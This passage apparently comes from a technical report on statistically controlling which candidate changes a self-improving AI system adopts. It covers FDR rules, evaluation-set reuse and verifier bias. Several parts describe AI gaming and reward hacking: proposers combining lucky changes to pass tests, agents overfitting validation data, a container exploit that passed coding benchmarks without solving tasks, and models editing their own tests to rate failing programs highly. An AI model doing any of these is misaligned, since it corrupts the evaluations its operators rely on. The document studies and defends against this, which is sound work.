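The logarithm comes from allowing for the worst possible pattern of dependence, since the argument assumes nothing about how the tests are related. We can divide the range of p-values that could pass test j into slices of width b0 × ξ_j. A worthless candidate's p-value falls in any one slice with probability at most b0 × ξ_j. The candidate can pass from the k-th slice only if there have already been at least k − 1 adoptions, so it makes up at most 1/k of all adoptions. Summing over the slices, its expected share of adoptions is at most b0 × ξ_j × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j), which is at most b0 × ξ_j × (1 + log j).

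With ξ_j = 6/(π²j²), the schedule from the ledger, the sum is about 1.57, so b0 can be as high as 0.0318 for α = 0.05. The thresholds before the first adoption are the same as in LORD++. After the adoption at step 3, the next threshold is 0.0014, compared with 0.0161 in LORD++. If the fourth candidate still passes, the threshold at step 5 is 0.0016 instead of 0.0348, about 20 times lower.

The gap grows with time. The table below gives approximate thresholds for the 260th candidate after 40 evenly spaced adoptions, the latest at step 259, with α = 0.05. LORD++ and both versions of LOND use the default schedule.

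| Rule | Dependence allowed for FDR control | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LORD++ | None | 0.004 |
| LOND | Positive | 0.0003 |
| LOND, divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j | Any | 0.00005 |
| Modified LORD, inverse-square coefficients | Any | 0.00001 |
| Bonferroni, limit of 260 tests known | Any | 0.0002 |
| Modified LORD, limit of 260 tests known | Any | 0.0012 |

Without a limit on the number of tests, modified LORD is stricter here than a Bonferroni correction for 260 tests. A known limit makes a large difference because it lets the operator use the same coefficient for every test. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (Robertson and Wason, 2018) derives these constant coefficients. Even with them, the first threshold for 260 tests is about 0.00003, compared with 0.0002 under Bonferroni, and modified LORD becomes less strict than Bonferroni only after five or six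 adoptions. An operator who knows the number of candidates and expects few adoptions would do better with Bonferroni, which also controls the familywise error rate.

### FDR in simulations with dependent tests

Robertson and Wason simulated streams of 50, 100 and 1,000 tests in which every pair of test statistics had a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5. Comparisons of two equally precise candidates with one stored score also have a correlation of 0.5. The share of real effects ranged from 1% to 100%, the target FDR was 5%, and each setting had at least 10,000 runs. The FDR of LORD++ and LOND stayed below the target in every setting. SAFFRON's FDR reached about 8% with 1,000 tests when around 5% of the hypotheses were real effects, but only for one of the three distributions of effect size. Robertson and Wason suggest that correlation made SAFFRON overestimate the number of real effects and set its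 thresholds too high.

They recommend ordinary LORD++ and LOND under moderate dependence, because the versions built for any dependence detected far fewer real effects. When the number of tests had no known limit, modified LORD detected fewer real effects than Bonferroni-style alpha-spending at all three stream lengths. The results for streams of 50 or 100 tests are weak evidence that LORD++ is robust. Its FDR there was close to zero, probably because its flat default schedule made any rejection unlikely. In a later review, Robertson and colleagues describe LORD++ as robust in practice to positive dependence but not to arbitrary dependence.

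Drug trials that compare many treatments with one control group resemble the stored-score case more closely. *Online error control for platform trials* (Robertson, Wason and colleagues, 2022) simulated trials of 5 to 20 treatments, with 50 patients per treatment and a target of 2.5%. The treatments entered together, in batches, with staggered starts or one after another. When no treatment worked, testing each one at 2.5% gave an FDR of up to 40%. The online rules kept it at or below the target, except for SAFFRON, which gave about 3%.

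Fisher's simulation used 500 tests in blocks of 1, 5, 10 or 50, with correlations of 0.3 or 0.6 inside each block and none between blocks. LORD and SAFFRON used only earlier blocks to set their thresholds, and both controlled the FDR in every setting over 1,000 runs. These settings meet the conditions of his theorem, so the simulation confirms the result but doesn't show what happens when the conditions fail. SAFFRON behaved differently in Robertson and Wason's study, which is consistent with the theory because the correlations in their streams were neither local nor always positive.

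All of these results concern an average over runs. Javanmard and Montanari warn that correlation can make the false share in a single run vary widely, as it did with the 20 tied candidates. Correlation among good candidates can also make the mFDR and the FDR differ. Javanmard and Montanari simulated 3,000 tests with a fixed threshold, where the 300 real effects had a correlation of 0.9, so a run tended to detect many of them or very few. The mFDR was below 20%, while the FDR was above 60%. An operator whose good candidates all depend on the same few tasks could face a similar gap. In experiments by Zrnic and colleagues, however, the two rates were almost identical unless real effects were rare.

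## Reusing one evaluation set for many candidates

Tests that share a control group or a stored score share noise by accident. In an adoption loop, the proposer usually also sees how earlier candidates scored and uses those results to draft the next one. If the operator tests the new candidate on the same tasks, those tasks have already influenced the candidate. A holdout is evaluation data that is not used to create candidates, but this feedback gradually brings information from that data into their design.

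Suppose a proposer submits 100 small changes, each affecting a different kind of task, and none makes any real difference. About half score slightly above the incumbent by luck. With the ledger's settings, LORD++ has at most a 2.5% chance of adopting any of the 100. The proposer then combines the 50 or so lucky changes and submits the combination as candidate 101. Its true gain is still zero. But each lucky change adds an apparent gain of about 0.8 standard errors, or 40 in total, and the combination's standard error is only about seven times that of a single change. The combination therefore appears better than the incumbent by 5.6 of its own standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.00000001.

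No threshold in the ledger would stop candidate 101. The scores already on record show that it will pass, which breaks conditional super-uniformity and so voids both the mFDR and the FDR guarantee. A stricter schedule doesn't help, because a proposer that starts with 200 changes instead of 100 can reach a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵. The operator has to change either the data used for the test or what the proposer learns from it.

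### Freezing the candidate

Evidence-Gated Research requires freezing each candidate before its test. To measure the value of this rule, Guo simulated candidates that gain a lot in a development environment but only 0.01 in an audit environment. A candidate qualified for adoption only if its gain exceeded 0.01 in both, so every adoption would be false. The test used 800 paired observations per environment and adopted a candidate if its smallest e-value reached 20, which should happen at most 5% of the time for a candidate that doesn't qualify.

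Guo compared three procedures, each with 1 to 64 variants to pick from. The first picked a variant using four separate development observations, froze it and then tested it. The second ran the full test on every variant, picked the one with the strongest evidence and counted that evidence towards adoption. The third picked its variant the same way as the second, but discarded the evidence and tested the variant again on new data. The table gives the percentage of false adoptions in 100,000 trials.

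| Variants | Frozen before the test | Picked and tested on the same data | Picked, then tested on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.223 | 0.042 |
| 16 | 0.062 | 0.988 | 0.059 |
| 64 | 0.052 | 3.802 | 0.063 |

With 64 variants, reusing the data made false adoptions about 73 times as common, and using new data removed the increase. The proposer can therefore use everything it has learned, as long as the adoption decision is based only on data it has not learned from.

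The experiment covers only a mild form of the problem, since no variant was built from the results of others, as candidate 101 was. The increase is what we would expect from picking the best of 64 variants, because 64 separate chances of about 0.06% add up to roughly 3.8%. A Bonferroni correction could have handled it. The 3.8% is still below the permitted 5% because this test is much stricter than necessary. With an exact 5% test, the best of 64 independent variants would pass about 96% of the time. Guo calls the experiment a stress test, not an estimate of the risk in a deployed system.

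### Fresh tasks for every candidate

Testing each candidate on fresh tasks preserves the mFDR guarantee of LORD++. The used tasks can still be added to the development data.

It is difficult to find enough fresh tasks. At 2,000 tasks per test, 260 weekly candidates need 520,000 tasks. The forest-cover experiment had a pool of 60,000 evaluation examples, enough for 30 such tests, but a single run could make 1,600 comparisons. A live service constantly produces new cases, but somebody has to establish which answers were right. Screening candidates on development data helps, because the operator then uses fresh tasks only on those with a good chance of passing.

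### Limiting what each answer reveals

If the operator has to reuse a holdout, each answer should reveal as little about it as possible. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, which the analyst can query only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst has full access to the training data and asks for averages, such as a model's accuracy. Thresholdout computes each average on both sets. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average, which the analyst could have computed anyway. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average plus random noise and deducts one unit from a budget B. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

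The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a theory developed to protect personal data. Replacing any one task in the holdout changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε = 2B/(σn), B is the budget, n is the number of tasks in the holdout and σ sets the amount of noise. With 10,000 tasks, a σ of 0.01 and a budget of 20, ε is 0.4 and the factor is about 1.5. The proposer therefore learns too little about any single task to tailor a candidate to many of them.

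The noise is a serious drawback for an adoption loop because a σ of 0.01 adds a typical error of one percentage point to an answer, which would hide a half-point improvement. Halving the noise also halves the budget for the same ε. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) objects that the method can handle only a limited number of "bad" hypotheses, and that this limit grows with the square of the holdout's size.

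In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a different restriction for machine-learning competition leaderboards. Their Ladder algorithm updates the best score only when a new entry beats it by a large enough margin, and it rounds the score it releases. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) reduce the feedback to one bit, telling the proposer only whether the model beat the best so far.

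Their guarantee comes from counting the possible patterns of yes and no answers. If a proposer makes at most 50 submissions, about 14 million patterns can lead to the seventh improvement. Each pattern leads to one model that does not otherwise depend on the validation data, so a bound that holds for all 14 million models at once holds for whichever one the search produces. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, the first model's measured accuracy is within about 2.4 percentage points of its true accuracy, and the seventh model's is within about 4.7.

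These bounds apply to each model's score, not to the decision to adopt it. The bit is "yes" for any measured improvement, however small, so the Ladder can adopt worthless candidates. With the margins above, the operator can be sure that the seventh model is better than the first only if it scores more than 7.1 points higher. A tighter version of the bound reduces the margins by up to half when accuracy is far from 50%.

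### Counting the possible decisions

An adoption test can use the same counting argument directly. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) applies it to medical software, where large test sets are hard to collect and methods like Thresholdout often add too much noise. The developer learns only whether the operator approved each change.

The developer's possible choices then form a tree. There is one first candidate, two possible second candidates (one for each decision on the first) and four possible third candidates. Over T tests, the tree contains 2^T − 1 candidates, which nobody has to list. Each candidate follows from a history of decisions and not from the test data, so each has a valid p-value. If the chance of a false approval anywhere in the tree is at most α, it is also at most α on the path the developer follows.

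A plain Bonferroni correction over this tree is very strict. With an α of 0.1 and 15 tests, it gives each candidate a level of about 0.000003. With 50 tests, the level is about 10⁻¹⁶. Feng and colleagues use the budget better in three ways:

- After an approval, the approved candidate's share of α passes to later candidates. This is called alpha-recycling.
- A further version takes account of the correlation between successive candidates. Similar models tend to make the same errors, so testing both uses less of the budget than testing two unrelated ones.
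- The last version asks the developer to specify in advance how they would update the model if they ignored all test results. The closer the real candidates are to these hypothetical ones, the less the correction costs.

Unlike the rewards in LORD++, recycling adds no new budget and only moves the original α around.

To test the error control, Feng and colleagues started with the best possible model, so that any change would make it worse. A simulated developer proposed up to 50 changes, all tested on the same 100 observations, and used the approvals to guide later proposals. When each test used a significance level of 0.1 without correction, at least one inferior change was approved in 75% of 400 runs. The test results suggested that AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones, had risen by at least 0.02, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.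 All the corrected methods kept the chance of a bad approval at or below 10%.

The 75% doesn't measure the harm from reuse, because even with fresh data, fifty independent tests at that level would produce at least one false approval more than 99% of the time if every candidate were tied with the incumbent. The gap between the implied and true AUC is better evidence of overfitting, although selecting lucky results also contributes to the gap.

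In a second simulation, a developer retrained a model on new data and made up to 15 submissions, most of them real improvements. Plain Bonferroni approved an average of two submissions, compared with 4.5 for recycling and 5.5 for the most elaborate version. The final AUC was about 0.80 with the most elaborate version and 0.75 with Bonferroni. The methods ranked in the same order on hospital data about dangerously low blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

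### REUSE

In September 2026, Sun and colleagues applied the counting argument to long runs with several candidates per round. Their procedure, REUSE, promises that with probability at least 1 − α, every adoption in the whole run is a real improvement. It makes two assumptions:

- The evaluation set is a random sample of the tasks that matter, independent of the starting system, the development data and the proposer's own random choices.
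- The evaluation set influences later candidates only through the adoption decisions. The proposer never sees a score or a list of failed tasks.

Within these limits, the proposer can use any model or method. But both assumptions are easy to break. If the tasks come from a public benchmark, the language model that proposes changes may have seen them in training. An engineer who reads the failed tasks and suggests a fix also gives the proposer more information than the decisions alone.

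At round t, after p earlier adoptions and with K candidates per round, REUSE gives each comparison an error budget of

δ = α·w_t·v_p / (C(t−1, p)·K^(p+1))

where w_t = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v_p = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)). The factor C(t−1, p) counts the ways to choose which earlier rounds ended in an adoption. K^p counts the ways to choose the winners of those rounds, and one more factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The weights w_t and v_p divide α among the rounds and the possible numbers of adoptions.

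For the proof, we fix the starting system, the development data and the proposer's random choices. Each possible history of decisions then leads to one incumbent and one set of candidates, whatever the evaluation tasks are, so every comparison in the tree has a valid sign test. Adding δ over all comparisons that could occur at round t after p adoptions gives α·w_t·v_p. Adding these amounts over all t and p gives at most α, because each set of weights sums to 1. The chance of an error anywhere in the tree is therefore at most α.

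The budget for a single comparison can become extremely small. An example is round 100 after three adoptions, with eight candidates per round and α = 0.05. Here w_t is 1/10,100, v_p is 1/20, C(99, 3) is 156,849 and 8⁴ is 4,096, so δ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. REUSE splits this equally between the sign test and a lower bound on the gain. If the candidate and the incumbent differ on 100 tasks, the candidate has to win 89 of them, compared with 70 at the ledger's threshold of 0.00004. In a set of 2,000 tasks, 89 wins and 11 losses are a gain of 3.9 percentage points. With 10,000 tasks and the same rate of disagreement, a measured gain of about 1.9 points is enough.

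Screening candidates on development data makes the test far less strict. If the operator tests only the one chosen candidate on the evaluation set, K is 1 and t counts only the rounds with a test. The fourth test after three adoptions has a budget of 0.05/(20 × 20), or 0.000125, which is about 300 billion times the earlier figure.

### What an adoption reveals

REUSE usually becomes stricter after an adoption, while LORD++ becomes more lenient. Sun and colleagues show that some tightening is necessary if a proposer learns from decisions on a reused evaluation set.

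In one construction, a proposer adds a meaningless feature to a real improvement so small that the candidate passes only if the feature happens to look good on the evaluation set. Each adopted candidate is a real improvement, but the proposer also learns from its adoption that the feature is a lucky one. After P such adoptions, the proposer submits all the lucky features together with no new improvement, and this worthless candidate passes. To prevent this, the logarithm of 1/threshold must grow roughly as P × ln(Kt/P), because growth proportional to P is too slow. REUSE tightens its threshold at about the required rate.

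The proof covers a particular class of threshold rules and uses graded scores, so it does not establish the same requirement for every test on pass/fail tasks. It also concerns the chance of making any false adoption, whereas a 5% FDR target would allow one false adoption after 40 genuine ones. But a proposer with many lucky features could combine them in several groups and get several worthless candidates adopted, and LORD++ would relax its thresholds after each adoption.

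### New tasks after each adoption

Sun and colleagues suggest that future methods could refresh the evaluation set periodically. One form of this works with LORD 1, the version of LORD that depends only on the latest adoption. The following argument is original, not a published theorem.

Suppose the operator reveals only the decisions, tests one candidate at a time and draws a new evaluation set after every adoption. Until the next adoption, the proposer sees only rejections from the new set, so its candidates don't depend on which tasks the set contains, and each has a valid p-value. The chance that the period before the next adoption ends in a false one is at most the sum of the thresholds reserved for that period. Under LORD 1, that sum is W0 before the first adoption and b0 before each later one.

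If R is the total number of adoptions, the expected number of false adoptions is at most W0 + b0 × E[R]. When W0 + b0 is at most α, this bound is no more than α × E[max(R, 1)], so the mFDR is at most α. The argument doesn't work for LORD++ because LORD++ carries unused parts of its thresholds from one period into the next, and those parts would count twice.

An operator who makes 40 adoptions from 260 candidates would need 41 evaluation sets instead of 260. At 2,000 tasks each, that is 82,000 tasks instead of 520,000. The drawbacks are that LORD 1 is stricter than LORD++ and that the proposer must work without scores from the evaluation set.

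### The forest-cover results

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with seven other rules in their forest-cover experiment. Best-of-K and the four rules below it in the table adopt the candidate with the largest measured gain, if that gain is positive. These rules imitate the published systems SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and AlphaEvolve, and differ mainly in which earlier versions the proposer sees or edits. The PACE-style rule, modelled on ZayxShawn's method, tests each candidate at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni-style rule divides that level by 1,600. The table gives totals over 30 runs and the average final gain in percentage points.

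| Rule | False / all adoptions, 2,000 examples | Gain | False / all adoptions, 10,000 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 75 / 390 | 7.04 | 71 / 426 | 7.19 |
| SICA-style | 72 / 370 | 6.36 | 62 / 376 | 6.56 |
| DGM-style | 34 / 193 | 3.89 | 18 / 217 | 4.03 |
| Elite | 89 / 429 | 6.72 | 59 / 410 | 6.85 |
| Niche-elite | 71 / 370 | 6.46 | 44 / 373 | 6.37 |
| PACE-style | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 3 / 243 | 7.23 |
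| Bonferroni-style | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0 / 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0 / 177 | 7.19 |

None of REUSE's 274 adoptions was false, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. It made fewer than half as many adoptions as the best-of-K rule.

However, the experiment gives little evidence that learning from a reused set caused the false adoptions. The PACE-style and Bonferroni-style rules let the proposer see every score on the evaluation set, and together they made only seven false adoptions among 668. Most of the errors came from rules that used no test.

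Much of REUSE's gain probably came from how it used the 20,000 development examples. Its proposer could collect improvements on them before submitting a candidate, and it made only about four tests per run in ten additional runs with 2,000 evaluation examples. When Sun and colleagues tried a version that tested a candidate in every round, it averaged 1.0 adoptions per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000, fewer than the Bonferroni-style rule in both cases. The correction for possible histories therefore makes improvements much harder to adopt unless good development data keeps the number of tests low.

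Sun and colleagues ran another experiment to isolate the effect of the final test. They cut the development set to 500 examples and loosened the screening, so that more poor candidates reached the evaluation set. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine worthless candidates and made 47 adoptions, none of them false. Without the final test, the same process made six false adoptions, and the worst lowered accuracy by 0.56 points. The final gains with and without the test did not differ significantly.

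REUSE also uses the same evaluation set to calculate how much the system has improved since the start. With 10,000 examples, its direct comparison with the starting system guaranteed a gain of 5.33 points on average, and the true gain was 7.19. The guaranteed gain never exceeded the true gain in the 60 runs. An auditor can use the guaranteed gain, but the operator must keep it from the proposer while the search continues.

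### How much reuse overfits in practice

Bertran and colleagues cite studies from 2019 that found much less overfitting to public benchmarks than would be expected in the worst case, even though researchers had reused the benchmarks for years and adjusted their models after each result. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for old benchmarks, and Roelofs and colleagues examined competition leaderboards. In both studies, improvements on the old data largely carried over to new data.

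Bertran and colleagues suggest that this is because successful methods are simple to describe. A machine-learning project may involve hundreds of results, but the final method is often a short list of familiar choices. A short description can't contain much information about individual test examples.

Experiments on eight datasets tested the idea with research agents based on the language model Claude Opus. One agent searched for a good model using validation scores. Another compressed the first agent's method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A new agent then tried to reproduce the result using only the prompt and the training data. Prompts of 32 tokens largely preserved performance. In one language-modelling example, 16 tokens were enough, but performance fell sharply at eight.

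The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. For a 32-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 50,000 validation examples, it allows an error of about 6 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely.

In the same work, agents that received only the one-bit answer did as well as agents that saw full scores, or better. This result matters more to an operator than the previous one because, if it holds for other proposers, the operator can withhold scores from the evaluation set with little loss in performance.

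The same agents overfitted when Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the result on it at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen. Compressing the method into a short prompt removed the false advantage. When used to detect such exploitation, compression caught every case and wrongly flagged 9% of the honest checkpoints. The mild overfitting on public benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a proposer will not overfit when it can read the evaluation tasks and has a strong incentive to pass.

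Many adoptions can also be false even when the score is only slightly overfitted. In the forest-cover experiment with 2,000 examples, the best-of-K rule overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points, but 19% of its adoptions were false. The final score depended mostly on the large real improvements, and the many small changes adopted alongside them were often worthless.

Overfitting was stronger in a study with much less data. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, Shin (2026) had coding agents look for better ways to combine 23 forecasts of euro-area economic growth. Three separate searches ran 661 experiments in total, all scored on the same 65 forecast dates, and the agents kept any change that reduced the error. After the searches ended, Shin assembled data for 2017 to 2025 and scored each final method on it once.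 The table gives the change in forecast error compared with a simple average of the forecasts.

| Search | Search period | Later period | Later period without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | −14.2% | −5.5% | −13.9% |
| Run 2 | −49.0% | −18.9% | −26.1% |
| Run 3 | −19.2% | +8.9% | +16.5% |

Two of the three methods still beat the simple average, but each kept only about 39% of its original advantage. The third looked better than Run 1 during the search but turned out worse than the simple average. With only 36 quarters in the later period, none of the improvements was statistically significant, and Shin treats the p-values as descriptive.

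Some of the decline may be due to changes in the economy rather than overfitting. The best method from the original forecasting study, which the agents did not help design, also fell from an 8.4% advantage to 2.6%. Shin notes that the language model may know something about the later period from its training, so even this holdout may be partly contaminated. Still, each search tried at least 200 versions on 65 dates, and a lucky pattern is much easier to find in a set that small than in the 5,000 or more validation examples available to the agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiments.

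## Errors in the verifier that scores candidates

Fresh tasks and limited feedback stop a proposer from fitting its candidates to particular tasks, but they don't help with errors in the verifier, which scores new tasks the same way as old ones. If the verifier scores a certain kind of answer too highly, a candidate that produces more of those answers will look better on any sample of tasks the operator draws.

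### Two null hypotheses

Let Δ be the true average difference in quality between the candidate and the incumbent, and Δ_V the average difference in the verifier's scores. Then

Δ_V = Δ + B

where B is the verifier's average error on the candidate's outputs minus its average error on the incumbent's. A sign test on the verifier's results gives a valid p-value for the hypothesis that Δ_V ≤ 0, which means that the verifier scores the candidate no higher. The operator wants to test whether Δ ≤ 0. If B is positive, a slightly worse or equal candidate can have Δ ≤ 0 and Δ_V > 0. The hypothesis under test is then false, and a good test will reject it, but the adoption is still a mistake.

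An error that affects both versions equally does not create this problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a language-model judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. With those error rates, any system with 60% true accuracy scores 66%. The judge shrinks a real gain of 5 points to 3 but doesn't create a gain where there is none. If the candidate writes more confidently when it is wrong, the judge might pass 35% of its wrong answers. At 60% true accuracy, the candidate would then score 68% instead of 66%, so B would be 2 points.

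### Random error and bias

Random verifier errors mostly make real improvements harder to detect. Suppose a candidate beats the incumbent on 3.5% of tasks and loses on 1.5%, a true gain of 2 points. With 2,000 tasks and a perfect verifier, it passes the ledger's first threshold of 0.0152 about 97% of the time. If the verifier reverses one verdict in ten at random, the gain shrinks to 1.6 points and the two versions appear to differ on 21% of tasks instead of 5%. The candidate now passes only 27% of the time. A worthless candidate is no more likely to pass than before, because the reversals favour neither version. The operator can recover the lost power by increasing the test to about 13,000 tasks.

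When the verifier is biased toward a candidate, testing on more tasks makes a false adoption more likely. Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, but the verifier adds 2 points (0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1) to its average score for style. The paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 2,500 tasks, the standard error is 0.5/√2500, or 1 point, so the style bonus equals two standard errors. Passing at a significance threshold of 0.01 requires a lead of 2.33 standard errors, which the candidate reaches about 37% of the time. With 10,000 tasks, the bonus equals four standard errors and the candidate passes about 95% of the time. With 100 tasks, it passes less than 3% of the time.

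### How the style bonus funds later mistakes

Suppose a proposer submits ten candidates to the ledger, all with the same true quality. Each uses slightly more of a style the verifier rewards, such as longer answers, so it scores 2 points higher than the version before it. With 10,000 fresh tasks per test, the first candidate passes about 97% of the time. Adopting it raises the second candidate's threshold from 0.0038 to 0.0190, and adopting the second raises the third's to 0.0359. In about 86% of runs, all ten candidates pass.

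Every adoption is then false, but nothing in the ledger looks wrong. The ten thresholds add up to 0.38, so the estimated share of false adoptions is 3.8%, below the 5% target. The earlier bound for inflated p-values doesn't help either, because a false pass at the first threshold is about 64 times as likely as it should be.

The false adoptions also make later mistakes unrelated to style more likely. After ten adoptions in a row, a tied candidate with no style bonus has a 4.7% chance of passing, compared with about 0.013% after no adoptions.

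With 2,500 tasks per test, the second candidate's chance of passing depends more on the first result. The first candidate passes about 43% of the time. The second passes about 47% of the time if the first passed and 25% if it failed.

### Tests that pass incomplete work

Unit tests seem less prone to this problem than judges, but audits of well-known benchmarks have found many faults. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, in which a model changes real software and hidden tests decide whether it succeeded. Reviewers using investigator agents judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and software engineers judged 34.1% broken. Both groups looked only at the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so the audit may have missed faults in the other tasks.

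The most dangerous fault for an adoption loop is a test that checks too little of the requested feature, which lets an incomplete fix pass. The agent-assisted review found this fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers chose it as the most common problem in 9.4%. If the incumbent fails those tasks and a candidate passes half of them with incomplete fixes, the candidate gains about 2 to 5 percentage points without being any better.

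Expert screening doesn't remove all such faults. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened an earlier benchmark to produce the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A year later, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches. The paper also cites an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any task, because the official verifiers ran their tests in a container that the submitted patch could modify. A proposer that found this exploit would pass any threshold in the ledger.

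Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined the 27.6% of that benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If a test rejects everything, both versions fail the task and the only harm is lost statistical power. But if a test requires a function name that the instructions never mention, a candidate that happens to use that name gains a point without any real improvement.

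### Judges that reward presentation

Language-model judges often give higher scores to longer or more confident answers, to answers in a particular position, and to outputs of their own model. The last bias matters most when the candidate replaces the underlying model. If the new model belongs to the judge's family and the old one doesn't, every output from the new model may score slightly higher than it should.

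A judge can agree closely with people and still be biased. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated judges with different amounts of bias and noise. With ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement with human raters was about 0.80 to 0.90 (on common scales where 1 is perfect). With pass/fail verdicts, closer agreement reduced the risk, but at an agreement of 0.81 a nominal 5% test still gave false positives about 37% of the time. False positives can remain common at high agreement probably because reducing a judge's random noise makes the same bias easier to detect, as adding tasks does.

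Arawjo also gives a real example, using 860 essays by students learning English. Six judges from different providers scored the essays, and their average agreed fairly well with trained human raters (0.66 on one of these scales). A standard test on the judges' scores found a difference between the four essay topics, with a p-value of 0.00019, which would pass at every step shown in the worked ledger. The human ratings of the same essays gave a p-value of 0.47, so averaging the six judges had not removed the errors they shared.

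A verifier that checks the delivered work is harder to influence through presentation. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) have one model write the acceptance criteria without seeing the candidate's own account, while others run checks on the files the candidate produced. On 36 tasks where some of five attempts had succeeded and some had failed, this design ranked a successful attempt first on 30, compared with 24 for a judge that scores the record of each run. The comparison may overstate the new design's advantage, because a tie earns full credit if any of the tied attempts succeeded, and a verifier that issues broad verdicts produces more ties.

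A small bias can also change the scoring judge's decision. On 14 of the 36 tasks, its top two scores were less than 0.02 apart, so a style bonus of 0.02 would have moved the second-ranked attempt into first place.

### Candidates selected by the verifier

A proposer can exploit flaws in the verifier without looking for them. Suppose it drafts 50 candidates, scores them with the verifier on a development set large enough to make sampling noise negligible, and submits the one with the highest score. Among the drafts, true quality and verifier bias vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner has an apparent gain of about 3.2 points on average, half of it real and half bias.

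Once the proposer has used up the easy improvements, the candidates' true quality may vary by only 0.2 points. The winner's apparent gain is then about 2.3 points, of which 2.2 are verifier bias. Testing the winner on fresh tasks removes luck in the choice of tasks, but not this bias. Screening on development data therefore helps a lot when the verifier is sound, but can select for verifier errors when it isn't.

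### Systems that write their own checks

The problem is more direct if the system can change the verifier. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could edit both its program and the tests it used to judge that program. A hidden evaluation measured how well the program really played.

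In all 35 combinations of model and game, the model gave its final program a score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of these programs played worse than random. GPT-5.5 gave its Seaquest program a perfect score, but the program scored no points in the hidden evaluation. Rules that allowed only stricter tests, or required the program to beat a trivial program, didn't solve the problem. On Breakout, under each rule, four of the six models tested had lower final scores than with no protection.

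Some of these failures were accidental. A model that misinterprets the task can make the same mistake in the program and in the tests. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks. The verifiers made many mistakes even though the models were not judging their own solutions. Depending on the model, they failed to reject 3.7% to 20.8% of wrong solutions and failed to accept 29.8% to 78.9% of correct ones.

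In the results that Yin and colleagues examined in detail, at least 88% of the wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to a task. Such verifiers waste tasks but give neither version an advantage. Verifiers also accepted between 0.8% and 13.6% of deliberate attacks, such as faked signs of success, which is more serious for an adoption loop. Zhang and colleagues also found that generated verifiers mostly err by being too strict. Even their improved method accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Official verifiers more often erred by accepting wrong work.

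### Correcting the estimate with human labels

An operator can measure the verifier's bias by having people score a random sample of the tasks. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the sample to correct the result for the full set:

corrected difference = verifier's average difference on all N tasks + average of (human difference − verifier difference) on the n labelled tasks

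In the style example, the verifier's average difference is about 2 points. The human differences are about 2 points lower than the verifier's on average, so the corrected difference is close to zero. The operator can make this correction without knowing that style caused the error. The p-value also has to allow for the uncertainty in the correction, which is large if the labelled sample is small.

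In the essay example, Arawjo used 30 human labels per topic and obtained a corrected p-value of 0.31. Across 300 random choices of essays to label, the result was significant 5% of the time. The correction can also recover an improvement that bias has hidden. In a simulated example, a judge that rewarded length scored ordinary feedback almost the same as a shorter version that was really 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale. With 15 human labels per version, the corrected estimate of the improvement was 1.43 points.

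But the labels can be expensive. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that would be equally informative without the verifier as

n_eff = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where ρ is the correlation between the verifier's scores and the human ones (for a paired test, between their differences). Suppose ρ² is 0.4, which Arawjo suggests as the minimum for a useful judge. With 500 labels and 10,000 tasks, n_eff is about 806. If the human differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, a real gain of 2 points then passes the threshold of 0.0152 only about 15% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the operator needs about 4,400 labelled tasks, each with a human score for both versions.

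The correction depends on several conditions:

- The operator chooses the labelled tasks at random, and people score both versions on each of them.
- Nobody uses the labelled tasks to tune the verifier. Otherwise, the sample makes the verifier look more accurate than it is.
- The human scores measure the quality the operator cares about. If people also give extra credit for a confident style, the correction keeps that bias.
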